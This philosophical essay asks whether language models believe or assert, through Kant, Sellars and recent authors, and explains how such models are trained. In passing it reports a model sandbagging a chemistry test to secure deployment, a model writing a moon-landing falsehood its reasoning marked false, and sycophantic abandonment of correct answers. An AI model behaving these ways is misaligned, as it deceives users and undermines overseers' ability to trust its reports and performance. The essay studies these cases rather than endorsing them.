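# Whether language models hold beliefs or make assertions, if judging means answering to reasons

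## The question, and what a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Assistants built on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions in declarative sentences. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these sentences express something the model believes, and whether the model asserts anything by producing them.

A short exchange illustrates most of what they disagree about. A user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. The user replies that it is surely Sydney. The assistant may then apologise and agree, or it may keep to Canberra and give reasons: people often take Sydney for the capital because it is the largest city, but the federal parliament sits in Canberra, which Australia founded as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Real systems do both. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies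 Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates between 13 and 27.5 per cent when the user asserted a false counter-claim.

On any account, the first answer, "Canberra", states a belief only if something about the system amounts to taking Canberra to be the capital, and the sentence comes from that in the right way. The accounts disagree about how much "taking" requires. One demanding tradition runs from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom in the twentieth. It holds that to believe or assert something is to make a judgement, and that whoever makes a judgement answers to reasons for it. Many who accept this conclude that language models neither believe nor assert, because they do not answer to reasons. Whether language models answer to reasons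 depends on what they are and on what "answering to reasons" means.

### From text prediction to an assistant

To train a language model, software first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). An algorithm compares this forecast with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the forecast would have been slightly better. Developers call this stage pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has published every step of its training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining ran over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. To produce text, a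 program picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

The network at this point is a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey, describes it as a completion engine, good at continuing text and unreliable at following instructions. A base model that receives the question about Australia may continue with "Canberra", or with nine more quiz questions, since web pages contain both patterns. If the text so far is a forum post by someone who thinks Sydney is the capital, the best forecast of the next word may well be "Sydney". Good prediction therefore depends on tracking who is supposed to be writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026) gives the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue it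 plausibly, the network must track what Linda knows separately from what David knows.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's manual *What Broke & Why*, divides it into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of requests with good replies, and teaches form. Preference tuning teaches taste. People or other models rank alternative replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. In the version that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings and then scores the language model's output. The third kind is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Verma says this teaches "judgment". The word fits the engineering well enough, but the dispute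 is over whether passing a test amounts to judgement in the philosophers' sense.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but still has a large effect on behaviour. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that post-training for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.3 million worked examples and 200,000 preference pairs before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they reply, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes. Such a model may answer "Canberra" after several paragraphs in which Sydney came up and was dropped.

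Current systems also use tools. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, such as a request to search the web or run some code. The surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the token sequence, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop many times in pursuit of a task is an agent. Ordinary text contains almost no examples of such work, so developers now add a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the stage built at NVIDIA, which uses code repositories, commit histories, build logs and a small share of recorded agent sessions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5, with only high-level human direction, trained a scientific model that outperformed one from the journal *Science* at a hundredth of the size. In the Canberra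 exchange, an assistant with tools can look the matter up after the user objects, and its next reply can depend on what the page says.

Finally, post-training gives the assistant a recognisable personality. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* defines character training as post-training that shapes traits, values and manner, and notes that little about it was public by mid-2026. According to Marks and colleagues, the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, "the Assistant", which users interact with. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with Linda and David. But a reader can say what David believes without supposing that anybody has the belief, whereas the question about Canberra is whether anybody does. A separate difficulty is deciding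 whether the network, the running copy or the character could be the believer.

A conversation does not ordinarily change the network's weights. When the user writes "surely Sydney", those words join the sequence, and the network computes a continuation of the longer text. If the assistant changes its mind, the change is in what the same network does with more input.

### Two quick answers

Some people think that the quality of a language model's output settles whether it holds beliefs or makes assertions, and the output is now very good. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One of them depended on a calculation about black holes in very small universes that physicists had left unfinished in 2003 because it was too laborious. It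 is natural to say that a system that can do this surely believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

An example from the philosopher Ned Block shows that good replies count as evidence of belief only together with some assumption about how the system produces them. In 1981 he imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a table of all possible exchanges. Its replies would be as good as anyone's, but hardly anybody would say that it thinks. Language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out, and their capacity to memorise is limited. In any case, an unfinished calculation was not in the data to look up.

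Millière and Buckner make the same point by distinguishing performance on a task from the competence the task is meant to test. A model can succeed because the test questions were in its training data, or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the right answer. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the competence in question. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) gives an example. After an experimental round of training, a model with half a billion parameters correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, then added just as confidently that it is the country's largest city, has over three million inhabitants and lies on the northern coast. (It is inland, with about half a million.) The correct answer looks like knowledge on its own, but alongside the errors it could as easily be one more plausible sentence about a capital city.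 A far larger model would not make these mistakes, which is a reason to think better of its states. That still leaves open whether those states are beliefs, and someone who holds that belief requires answering to reasons can still ask whether the larger model does so.

Millière and Buckner criticise the opposite quick answer, that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They call this reasoning the redescription fallacy. They argue that it overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for things other than predicting text, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human beings for reproduction, but it does not follow that people doing arithmetic are only reproducing.

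The point about post-training is the weaker of the two, since Marks and colleagues would reply that the assistant is still, in large part, a prediction of what a certain character would write. That reply does not undermine the point about objectives. The survey's best illustration of that point is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" a piece, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. A system trained only to predict had come to depend on an internal record of what the text was about. Later work suggests that this record rests on a patchwork of local rules rather than a single consistent procedure, and Othello is much simpler than the real world. The experiment shows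 that "it predicts the next move" is true but omits the internal record behind the prediction, which a philosopher would want to know about. It does not show that the network believed anything about the board.

### Belief, judgement and assertion

The question so far has not distinguished belief, judgement and assertion, which usually occur together. A belief is the state of taking something to be so. A judgement is an act in which a thinker makes up her mind that something is so, in a way that others, or she herself later, can assess by reasons. An assertion is the speech act of putting something forward as true.

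Belief, judgement and assertion don't always occur together. A woman who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia may go forty years without mentioning it or thinking about it. She believes it throughout, without asserting it or making a fresh judgement. A man who wants a rival to lose a quiz tells him that the capital is Sydney, and so asserts something he believes is false. An actor whose line is "The capital is Sydney" says the same words as the liar but asserts nothing, and nobody in the audience can complain of having been misled.

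It can be unclear which of these human cases a language model's output resembles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test called MASK, which first elicits the model's stated belief and then checks whether the model writes the contrary under pressure from a user or from the operator's standing instructions. Under some instructions, the model wrote that the moon landing was a fake, while its chain of thought marked the claim as false and the request as low in harm. Anthropic counts this against the model's honesty, which treats the text as something like a lie. One could also compare the text to an actor's scripted line. Both descriptions assume that the model has a belief that the text contradicts. In this test, "belief" means the answer the model gives when it isn't under pressure, which is useful to measure whether or not it counts as a belief in the philosophical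 sense.

Disputes over the word "belief" often turn into disputes over consciousness. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagined a speaker whose audience rejects "beliefs", then "subjective distributions", then "representation", and finally "states". A commenter objected in earnest that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness that computers do not have. That claim needs an argument, because people keep their beliefs, in the ordinary sense of the word, even when they are not experiencing anything. The woman in the example still believes that Canberra is the capital while she is in dreamless sleep. Perhaps only a creature that is conscious some of the time can have beliefs, but that is a substantial thesis and does not follow from the meaning of the word. Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether its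 answer "Canberra" states a belief. Millière and Buckner make a similar distinction when they observe that a system could have a limited form of agency without being conscious.

### What "answerable to reasons" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and the argument against language models changes with each.

In the least demanding sense, something is answerable if it can be assessed as right or wrong. "Canberra" is the right name for Australia's capital and "Sydney" is wrong, regardless of what produced the answer. But an almanac's entries can be assessed this way too, and an almanac has no beliefs. A stricter sense requires that the system's internal states, and not only its printed words, can be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe how to test for this. Suppose a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether its internal activity at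 that point encodes "plural", change the activity to "singular", and see whether the model then writes the correct verb. If it does, they have evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, provided that some theory already specifies what the state is supposed to track. Such a theory usually appeals to the training that selected the state for its job. So there is a fair case that language models' internal states can also be assessed as right or wrong, and if answerability required no more than this, the claim that models lack it would probably be false.

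A more demanding sense is responsiveness, which means changing one's mind when there are relevant reasons to do so and not otherwise. The user who writes "surely Sydney" has offered no evidence beyond his own confidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, in which a model abandons a right answer after pushback that contains no new information, from *rational updating*, in which a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A responsive thinker does the second and avoids the first. Both are matters of degree, so experiments can bear on how responsive a given model is. "Surely Sydney" both expresses disagreement and names a rival answer, and *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two because either might change the model's answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when an apparently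 reliable source contradicts the user, models side with the source more often than with the user.

A changed answer also does not show by itself whether reasons changed it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens for its reply, and 43.2 per cent when limited to 1,024. The challenge was the same in both cases and contained no reason, so the extra corrections depended on what the model wrote before it answered again. But with the higher limit it also gave up more of its right answers, 13.6 per cent compared with 8.4, so the extra room did not simply make it better at telling good grounds from bad.

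Answerability can also mean accountability to other people. If a colleague says that the capital is Sydney and someone books a flight because of it, he may ask her why she said so, and she owes him a justification or a retraction. Brandom's account of assertion, in terms of the commitments a speaker takes on and the entitlements she can claim, concerns this sense of answerability. Accountability is distinct from responsiveness. A stubborn man who ignores all evidence still owes reasons for what he says, which is why his stubbornness is a fault, and a small child may respond well to evidence before anyone holds her to her word. An assistant will produce reasons for "Canberra" whenever a user asks. It is much less clear that it owes them, or that anything would count as failing to meet that obligation. Millière and Buckner's survey is useful on the other two senses, in its discussions of misrepresentation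 and reasoning, but does not address this one.

An argument that language models lack beliefs because they do not answer to reasons must use "answer to reasons" in only one of these senses. The claim that models do not answer to reasons is doubtful if the phrase means assessability. It is more plausible if the phrase means accountability, but then it is harder to accept that belief requires answering to reasons. A dog that believes its dinner is in the cupboard owes nobody a justification, so a philosopher who makes accountability the test must either deny that the dog believes this or explain why the dog is exempt.

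## Kant: judging as something a thinker does

In the second edition of *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787, B141–142), Kant explains judgement by contrasting two things someone might say about lifting an object: "When I carry a body, I feel a pressure of weight" and "The body is heavy."

With the first sentence, she reports only that when she holds the object, she feels a pressure. Someone else who picks it up and feels nothing does not contradict her, because each has reported only their own experience. With the second sentence, she claims that the object is heavy, whoever lifts it and whatever they feel. Anyone who denies this disagrees with her, and one of them is wrong. This is what it means to say that the judgement claims validity for everyone. The judgement need not be true, let alone logically necessary. But whoever makes it joins "body" and "heavy" as belonging together in the object,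 and the word "is" marks that claim.

Kant calls the other kind of connection "association", in which one representation brings up another because the two have often occurred together. "Representation" is his general word for sensations, images and concepts. For example, the word "Australia" may always make a man think of Sydney, even though he knows that Sydney is not the capital. The association may mislead him, but it cannot be false, because it is a fact about him and not a claim about Australia.

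In the *Prolegomena* (1783), Kant had drawn the line a little differently. He called sentences of the first kind "judgements of perception", valid only for the person who makes them, and contrasted them with "judgements of experience", which claim to hold for everyone. Interpreters disagree about whether he later gave up the idea of merely subjective judgements. Even if he kept it, a judgement of perception is the act of a thinker who compares her own perceptions, so it is no easier for a machine to make one.

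Kant connects judgement with self-consciousness by asking who combines the parts of a judgement. If one person thinks of a body and another thinks of heaviness, nobody has thought that the body is heavy. A single thinker has to combine the two. So, Kant argues, that thinker must be able to attach the words "I think" to each of her representations. A woman carrying boxes upstairs can judge that one of them is heavy without saying to herself "I think this box is heavy", but she could say it, and she would not first have to find out whose thought it was. A representation to which she could never attach those words would be nothing to her. Kant calls this self-consciousness apperception.

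Kant also holds that the senses give a thinker impressions but not their combination, which she has to supply herself. He calls this activity spontaneity, but it isn't arbitrary. She combines "body" and "heavy" under a rule that other people can apply too, so they can ask whether she has combined them correctly.

Whether spontaneity could have physical causes is disputed. In an essay in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Tobias Schlicht reviews the question and mentions a debate over whether the spontaneity of the understanding is absolute or only relative. This debate bears on whether earlier events can cause an act of judgement. If they cannot, no machine judges, but it is hard to see how a creature whose brain obeys physical laws could judge either. An argument that language models in particular cannot judge therefore needs the relative reading, on which an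 act of judgement may have causes and still be something the thinker does.

### The argument from association

A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and to a reader of Kant this sounds like association on a very large scale. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To judge is to combine representations as belonging together in the object, and not merely to pass from one to another because they have usually occurred together.
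2. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token from the tokens before it.
3. A system with only this training has learned only which tokens usually occur together.
4. To pass from token to token on that basis is to associate.
5. Therefore a language model associates and does not judge.

Premise 1 is Kant's account of judgement. Someone who thinks belief requires less than judgement, perhaps because animals and infants seem to have beliefs, can accept this account and deny that it matters for belief. Kant also connects judgement with the senses. In *Giving a Damn*, Haugeland (2024) outlines the first half of Kant's central argument as the claim that any object of intuition (sensory awareness) must be a possible object of judgement. It doesn't follow that any object of judgement must be a possible object of intuition, so the claim does not by itself rule out a thing that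 judges without sensing.

Premise 2 is true of base models but false of assistants, which have also gone through post-training. This is only a small problem for the argument, because its defender can rewrite the premise to say that both pretraining and post-training strengthen whatever happened to produce the desired output. But that description also fits much of a child's schooling, so the argument now depends on what such training can produce.

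That is the subject of premise 3, where the argument is weakest. It commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a network's training objective does not determine how the network meets it. A child who has drilled her multiplication tables may remember only the products in the drill, or she may have noticed that seven eights are seven more than seven sevens. The drill is the same either way, but testing her on a sum that was not in it can show which she has done. Othello-GPT's record of the board is a similar case in a network. Another comes from the original transformer, the 2017 design on which current language models are based. Its developers trained it to translate. When they looked inside, they found a part that seemed to work out which earlier noun a pronoun such as "it" refers to, although nobody had assigned any part of the network that job, which engineers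 had worked on for decades.

Kant borrows from lawyers a distinction between questions of fact and questions of right, and it counts against inferring capacity from history. How a family came to occupy a piece of land does not settle whether it is entitled to the land. Similarly, how a thinker acquired a concept does not settle whether she is entitled to use it. A network's training history is an account of acquisition, so it can't establish either that the network can judge or that it can't.

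A defender of premise 3 might reply that judging requires rules, and that a network has only numerical weights. The computer scientist Richard Evans, in his chapter of the same collection, discusses a counterexample, the Neural Logic Machine. This network draws logical consequences, and what it has learned applies to every object of a given type in every situation, yet nobody can extract the rule from its weights as a short sentence. Evans prefers explicit rules for his own program because people can read and check them, which is a good engineering reason but does not rebut the counterexample.

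Premise 4 has a different fault. For Kant, association connects representations in somebody's mind, and the woman who lifts the box does feel a pressure. A language model's probabilities don't report anything it feels. The probability attached to "Canberra" is the probability that this token comes next, not a weak judgement about the world. Seo (2026), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, argues that the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, forces every output into the form of a judgement about what is possible. But in the mistaken user's forum post, "Sydney" may get the higher probability, and it would be odd to conclude that the network now thinks Sydney is probably the capital.

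So the argument does not establish that language models merely associate, but its failure doesn't show that they judge. A system might keep an accurate record of its subject matter and follow general rules without taking anything to be so. The Kant scholar Henry Allison, whom Schlicht quotes, makes a similar point about computational pictures of the mind in general, saying that they leave out the self-conscious character of cognition. A Kantian would do better to drop the charge of association and argue that nobody does the combining in a language model.

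### Speaking and having goals of one's own

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann gave one reason for saying so in 2024. He imagines a tortoise that crosses a beach and, by an unbelievable coincidence, traces in the sand the solution to a problem that is ruining a passer-by's life. The tortoise has not told her what to do, because it had no intention of helping. ChatGPT is far more likely than a tortoise to produce good advice, but in Gubelmann's view a better success rate does not supply the missing intention. His argument goes like this:

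1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts, such as informing or warning.
2. Speech acts are actions, and actions require intentions.
3. To have an intention is to direct one's behaviour at a goal that is one's own.
4. Organisms have goals of their own, whereas the goals of an artefact come from outside it.
5. Language models are artefacts.
6. Therefore language models have no intentions and do not speak.

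Premise 4 comes from Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). A watchmaker designs and assembles a watch, and someone could calculate from its initial state where its hands will point on a given day in 2199. If it shows the wrong time, it is broken. An organism, by contrast, organises the matter it consists of. Even a single cell maintains its membrane and takes in what it needs, and when it stops, it is dead. Survival is therefore the cell's own goal, whereas showing the time is not the watch's own goal. Gubelmann calls this capacity material autonomy. He distinguishes it from cognitive autonomy, the ability to find one's own means to a given end, and from moral autonomy, the ability to reflect on whether the end is good.

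Gubelmann argues that an artificial system has intentions only if it makes sense to distinguish its malfunctioning from its doing wrong on purpose. We can draw this distinction for a police officer who writes down the wrong number plate, who may have misread it or may have wanted to get an innocent driver into trouble. But if ChatGPT gives a hunter such bad advice that he never gets near a deer, Gubelmann thinks it would be comical to ask whether the program was working perfectly and wanted to protect the deer. For such a goal to count as the system's own, the system would have to set it itself, rather than follow another layer of rules that its developers had imposed to prevent harm.

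The question no longer sounds so comical. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, described a trial in which OpenAI's o3 came across a document saying that a model that did too well on a chemistry test would not be deployed. In its chain of thought, o3 then planned to get some of the questions wrong. Researchers call this sandbagging. The distinction Gubelmann asks for makes sense here. A model that doesn't know the chemistry will fail with or without the document and should improve with more training in chemistry, whereas a model that is sandbagging will do better once the document is removed. This comparison doesn't rely on the chain of thought, which may not accurately describe what produced the answers. In a similar case from Anthropic's tests, about the moon landing, the model wrote a statement that its own reasoning had marked as false.

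The test still requires that the goal be the system's own. The moon-landing case doesn't meet this requirement, because the instructions supplied the goal. The chemistry case is less clear. The document gave o3 a reason to fail without telling it to. But if o3 had a preference for being deployed, that preference must have come from its training, and Gubelmann can say that training is also an outside source.

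But human goals also have outside sources, and people act on goals that others set for them. Gubelmann mentions soldiers, who are less responsible for what they do under orders. Yet a soldier who reports on command that a bridge is clear has still said that it is clear. Gubelmann could reply that, unlike the program, the soldier has goals of her own, because she is an organism. That may be right, but it repeats premise 4. The test was supposed to show independently that language models lack intentions, and with current systems it can do so only if one already accepts that artefacts cannot have goals of their own.

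Gubelmann weakens premise 4 himself. He grants that language models have cognitive autonomy, since nobody programmed the part that deals with pronouns. He calls them "organismic mechanisms", a class that should not exist on Kant's scheme, because Kant held that cognitive and moral autonomy come together and that only living things have either. If a machine can have cognitive autonomy without being alive, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also come to set its own goals. Gubelmann accepts this, and thinks such a machine would be a serious problem for Kantians because it would be close to a mind that could move from one body to another. His conclusion is about the models built so far, and he sees no sign that they set their own goals.

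Gubelmann's argument is about speaking, so even if it is sound, it applies to judgement only if judging is also an action directed at a goal. Kant does treat judging as something a thinker does, but it is not intentional in the way that speaking is. A person offered a thousand pounds to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia can say it, but she can't judge that it is in order to get the money. If judging does not serve goals in this way, Gubelmann's argument leaves open the possibility that a system without goals of its own could judge.

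### Unity without a self

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi agrees that language models have no self, but she thinks they can still perform something like Kant's synthesis, the combining of many representations into one whole. She first argued for this in a 2024 article, which Denson summarises and criticises in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. On Fazi's account, the mind is for Kant "a structure that structures", and so is a language model. To produce text, the model has to relate an enormous number of representations to one another, and the result is a fairly stable whole. The model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian *mare*, though it has no memories of summers by the Mediterranean. Fazi calls this whole a "world within", which differs from the world people talk about because the model's words do not refer to anything outside it.

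Fazi, replying to Denson in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, addresses the objection that Kant's "I think" rules out judgment by a language model because it seems to require a thinker. She argues that the subject Kant has in mind is a formal condition of any unified experience, not a person with a biography, and Kant says that it has no content of its own. She also proposes, without attributing the idea to Kant, that the unity in a language model belongs to the structure itself, which refers to itself without anyone reflecting on it.

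Denson accepts that language models synthesise and that their output is real language, but he rejects the idea that this language is about a separate world. He points out that when a model invents a court case, people can call this a mistake only because they take its sentences to be about the same world as their own. He draws on Donald Davidson's argument that nobody could recognise something as a language while finding it wholly untranslatable. Language models' connection to the world is indirect, through the people who wrote the training text, who had bodies and saw the things they wrote about. Denson would also drop the "I think". He prefers an account of synthesis from Edmund Husserl and the early Jean-Paul Sartre, in which experience comes together before any self reflects on it, as the successive views of a tree do when someone walks around it.

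Fazi replies that computers work entirely on representations, so an account of synthesis without representation does not fit them, and that the walk around the tree is a more human picture than Kant's. On Fazi's account, an output is true for the model as long as it coheres with the model's own encodings, so the invented court case is an error only for the people who read it.

Fazi's reply about error gives up the feature that distinguished judgement from association. The woman who says that the body is heavy can be wrong, and another person can tell her so. If a model's output answers only to the model's own encodings, it is like her other sentence, about the pressure she feels, which nobody else can dispute. Fazi's language models would then have rich and orderly internal representations but make no claims that are valid for everyone. Fazi might well accept this, since she takes no position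 on whether language models understand anything, but then she would not disagree with a Kantian who denies that they judge.

Denson does better on this point, because on his view the sentence "The capital is Sydney" is about Australia and is false. But he says people can interpret what a model writes without supposing that the model believes it. We can then assess the output as right or wrong, as we can the contents of an almanac. Neither of them gives an account on which a language model takes the sentence to be true.

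### A program built on Kant's plan

Evans wrote a program, the Apperception Engine, that has to meet Kant's conditions, rather than asking whether an existing system meets them. It is not a language model. Evans built it partly because he thinks predicting the next input is only part of making sense of the input. On his reading of Kant, making sense of input means reinterpreting it as a view of one world, in which lasting objects change according to general laws.

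Kant illustrates this with someone looking over a large house. She sees first the door and then the roof, though both exist at the same time. To see a house, she has to separate the order of her impressions from the order of things. The same separation distinguishes "I feel a pressure" from "the body is heavy".

Evans gave his program this task in miniature. The input was a series of 50 readings from two light sensors, each a noisy shade of grey, arriving one at a time. For every neighbouring pair, the program had to decide whether the two readings belonged to the same moment or to successive moments, which allows 2⁴⁹ arrangements. It also had to sort the shades under concepts and write rules that connected the concepts. It was free to do all this in any way that satisfied a list of conditions that Evans takes from Kant. For example:

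- every object must lie somewhere within a single space;
- if the program places one state of an object after another, it must have a causal rule that covers the change;
- if it treats two states as incompatible, it must have a rule that says things are always in one or the other.

The program sorted the shades into two classes, which amount to a sensor being on or off. It found that one of the two states passed from each sensor to its neighbour, and that a sensor in that state changed to the other at the next moment. To make this work with only two sensors, it assumed there was a third, which had supplied no readings, and filled in shades for it. A much simpler theory, in which all the shades count as the same and nothing ever happens, also meets Kant's conditions. The program rejected it because Evans had added a preference for finer distinctions, on which he says Kant gives no guidance.

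The rules apply to any sensor at any moment, and a later reading could show them to be wrong, so following them is very different from passing from one shade to the next out of habit. Evans also uses the program to interpret spontaneity. The program constructs the rules that bind it, and the only requirement is that the result be coherent as a view of one world. If he is right, an entirely mechanical system can do much of what Kant assigned to the understanding.

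Evans follows Kant in distinguishing the synthetic unity of apperception (connecting representations into one whole) from the analytic unity (being able to attach "I think" to each of them). His program is meant to achieve only the first, and he says it implements no aspect of self-consciousness. This is in some tension with his claim that the conditions for representing a single world are exactly the conditions for there being a self who perceives it. Either the program already has a self, or meeting those conditions is not enough for there to be one.

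Sorin Baiasu, writing in the same volume, thinks this is not enough. He is replying to an earlier and bolder claim, absent from Evans's chapter, that a computer running such a program would be a cognitive agent. When an aquarium warms, the mercury in its thermometer rises, but only the owner takes the rise to show that the water is warmer. Baiasu argues that a thinker must take its own states as showing something, and on Kant's view a system can do that only if it could become conscious of doing so. A pocket calculator can add two and two, but it cannot take the four as the result of an addition. The Apperception Engine combines its readings in a far more sophisticated way, but by Evans's own account it is no more aware of combining them than the calculator is of adding.

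Evans hopes to extend the program so that it perceives some of its own operations and has to construct a theory of them, as it does with the sensors. Its theory about itself could be false, just as a man can be wrong about why he lost his temper. Such a theory may not be what Kant's "I think" requires. The woman with the boxes can say she thinks this one is heavy without any theory about how her mind works.

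## Sellars: how a trained response becomes a claim

Kant describes a thinker who can already judge, but says much less about how a baby becomes one. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) agreed with Kant that judging is more than receiving impressions, and added an account of how people learn to do it. Training comes first in that account, so it is the natural one to compare with the training of a language model.

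### Knowing that something is green

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars asks what gives authority to a simple observation report such as "This is green". Empiricists had traditionally answered that the report gets its authority from the speaker's direct awareness that the thing is green, and that this awareness needs no support from anything else she knows. Sellars calls this answer part of the Myth of the Given.

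Sellars thinks that "This is green" expresses knowledge only if the report has authority and the speaker recognises that authority. A trained tendency to say it in front of green things in good light is not enough, since a thermometer has a similar tendency with respect to temperature and knows nothing. For Sellars, the report's authority can consist in its reliability, so that someone who hears it can infer that a green thing is there. To recognise this authority, the speaker must know that when she says "This is green" in standard conditions, something green is usually in front of her. That requires the concepts of green and of saying something, and some idea of which conditions are standard.

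An example from earlier in the essay shows what this second requirement adds. John sells ties and has only looked at them in daylight. When the shop installs electric lighting, he tells a customer that a blue tie is green, and the customer takes him outside to look again. John eventually learns to say, under the lamps, that such a tie only looks green. The tie still prompts him to think "green", but he now knows in which lighting he can trust that response.

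In section 36, Sellars draws the general conclusion that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. By comparison, a full description of a banknote's paper and ink leaves out that it is legal tender, because that is a matter of what its holder may do with it. When we say that John knows the tie is blue, we credit him with being able to justify saying so. Facts about John still matter, since he would not deserve that credit if he could offer no grounds. But it follows that no description of a brain, or of a network's weights, is by itself a statement that the person or model knows something.

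The requirement seems to start a regress. A man called Jones can know that something is green only if he knows that his reports of green are reliable. Presumably he learned this from earlier occasions when he said "green" and the thing was green. But to know that those things were green, he would already have had to know that his reports were reliable. The same problem arises for that earlier knowledge, so he could never have gained a first piece of knowledge.

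Sellars replies that Jones needs the knowledge now but need not have had it when the earlier cases happened. When Jones said "This is green" in front of the lawn as a small child, he expressed no knowledge. The adult Jones, who has the concepts, can remember that it happened and cite it as evidence. Hardly anyone remembers what they said about a lawn at the age of two, so the answer has to allow other evidence, such as more recent cases or the fact that people seldom correct him. Jones has to know these things too, so nobody can know just one thing, which Sellars accepts. Observations support general knowledge, which in turn supports observations, and the whole system is rational because people can question any part of it, though not every part at once.

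This is a demanding condition on knowledge. A three-year-old who fetches the green cup when asked seems to know which cup is green, though she could say nothing about standard conditions. The condition also applies only to knowledge, and people believe and assert many things they do not know. An argument that language models make no claims therefore needs something weaker from Sellars, an account of what makes a noise a claim.

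### Conforming before understanding

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, treats thinking as thinking out loud, so that to have a thought is to say something candidly or to be about to say it. He admits that this is radically oversimplified, but it lets him describe how a child learns to think by describing how she learns to talk. She begins by making noises that sound like words, which adults call words only "by courtesy and anticipation", and eventually she says actual words.

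A noise is a word because of its function, just as a piece of wood is a pawn because of how players move it. Sellars imagines Tom, who makes the sound "It is not raining" but could also seriously utter "It is raining and it is not raining", even when the weather matters to him. Although Tom makes the sound "not", he isn't saying *not*. Sellars thinks meaning depends much more on avoiding such combinations than on producing the right ones.

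A child cannot acquire these habits by obeying rules, because she would need a language to understand the rules. Sellars's solution is what he calls pattern-governed behaviour. The creature does not intend the pattern, but its behaviour shows one because something has strengthened the tendencies that fit the pattern and weakened those that do not. Natural selection shaped the dances of bees in this way. Parents do the same on purpose when they encourage a child to say "green" in front of grass and discourage it in front of tomatoes.

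Sellars distinguishes rules about what ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. "Children ought to call only green things green" is a rule of the first kind. A small child can conform to it without knowing that it exists, just as a station clock ought to show the right time though it can't obey anybody. The parents, who do understand the rule, infer from it what they ought to do to get the child to conform. Rules about what ought to be still apply to adults, since much of thinking is not action. A woman can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to think there is a burglar in it. Her thought can still be correct or incorrect, just as it can be right to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although nobody feels it on command.

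According to Sellars, every language includes three kinds of pattern-governed move:

- *language entry transitions*, in which a speaker responds to something she perceives, or to some of her own states, with suitable words;
- *intra-linguistic moves*, in which words follow words in patterns of valid inference;
- *language departure transitions*, in which a speaker responds to words with behaviour, as when she thinks "I will now raise my hand" and her hand goes up.

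Gauker (2025), comparing Sellars with Davidson, objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. The objection matters for machines because, if making an entry only means regularly producing a word in response to a stimulus, a camera wired to a loudspeaker can do it.

Sellars would add, among other things, that a full speaker can also talk about language. She can recognise a remark as a question or criticise an inference, including one of her own. By then she has gone from being trained by others to training others and herself. A child gropes towards all these abilities at once and they develop together, so Sellars warns against treating talk about language as a second stage that begins only when the first is complete.

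### Training a child and training a network

Pretraining closely fits Sellars's definition of pattern-governed behaviour, since it strengthens the tendencies that lead to good forecasts and the network need not intend anything. But engineers enforce a different pattern than parents do, because the network's forecasts ought to match the text even where a mistaken forum poster has written "Sydney". Truth affects the forecasts indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had learned as children to call things green mostly when they were green. A base model picks up both good and bad patterns of inference, and learns to some extent which kinds of writers use which.

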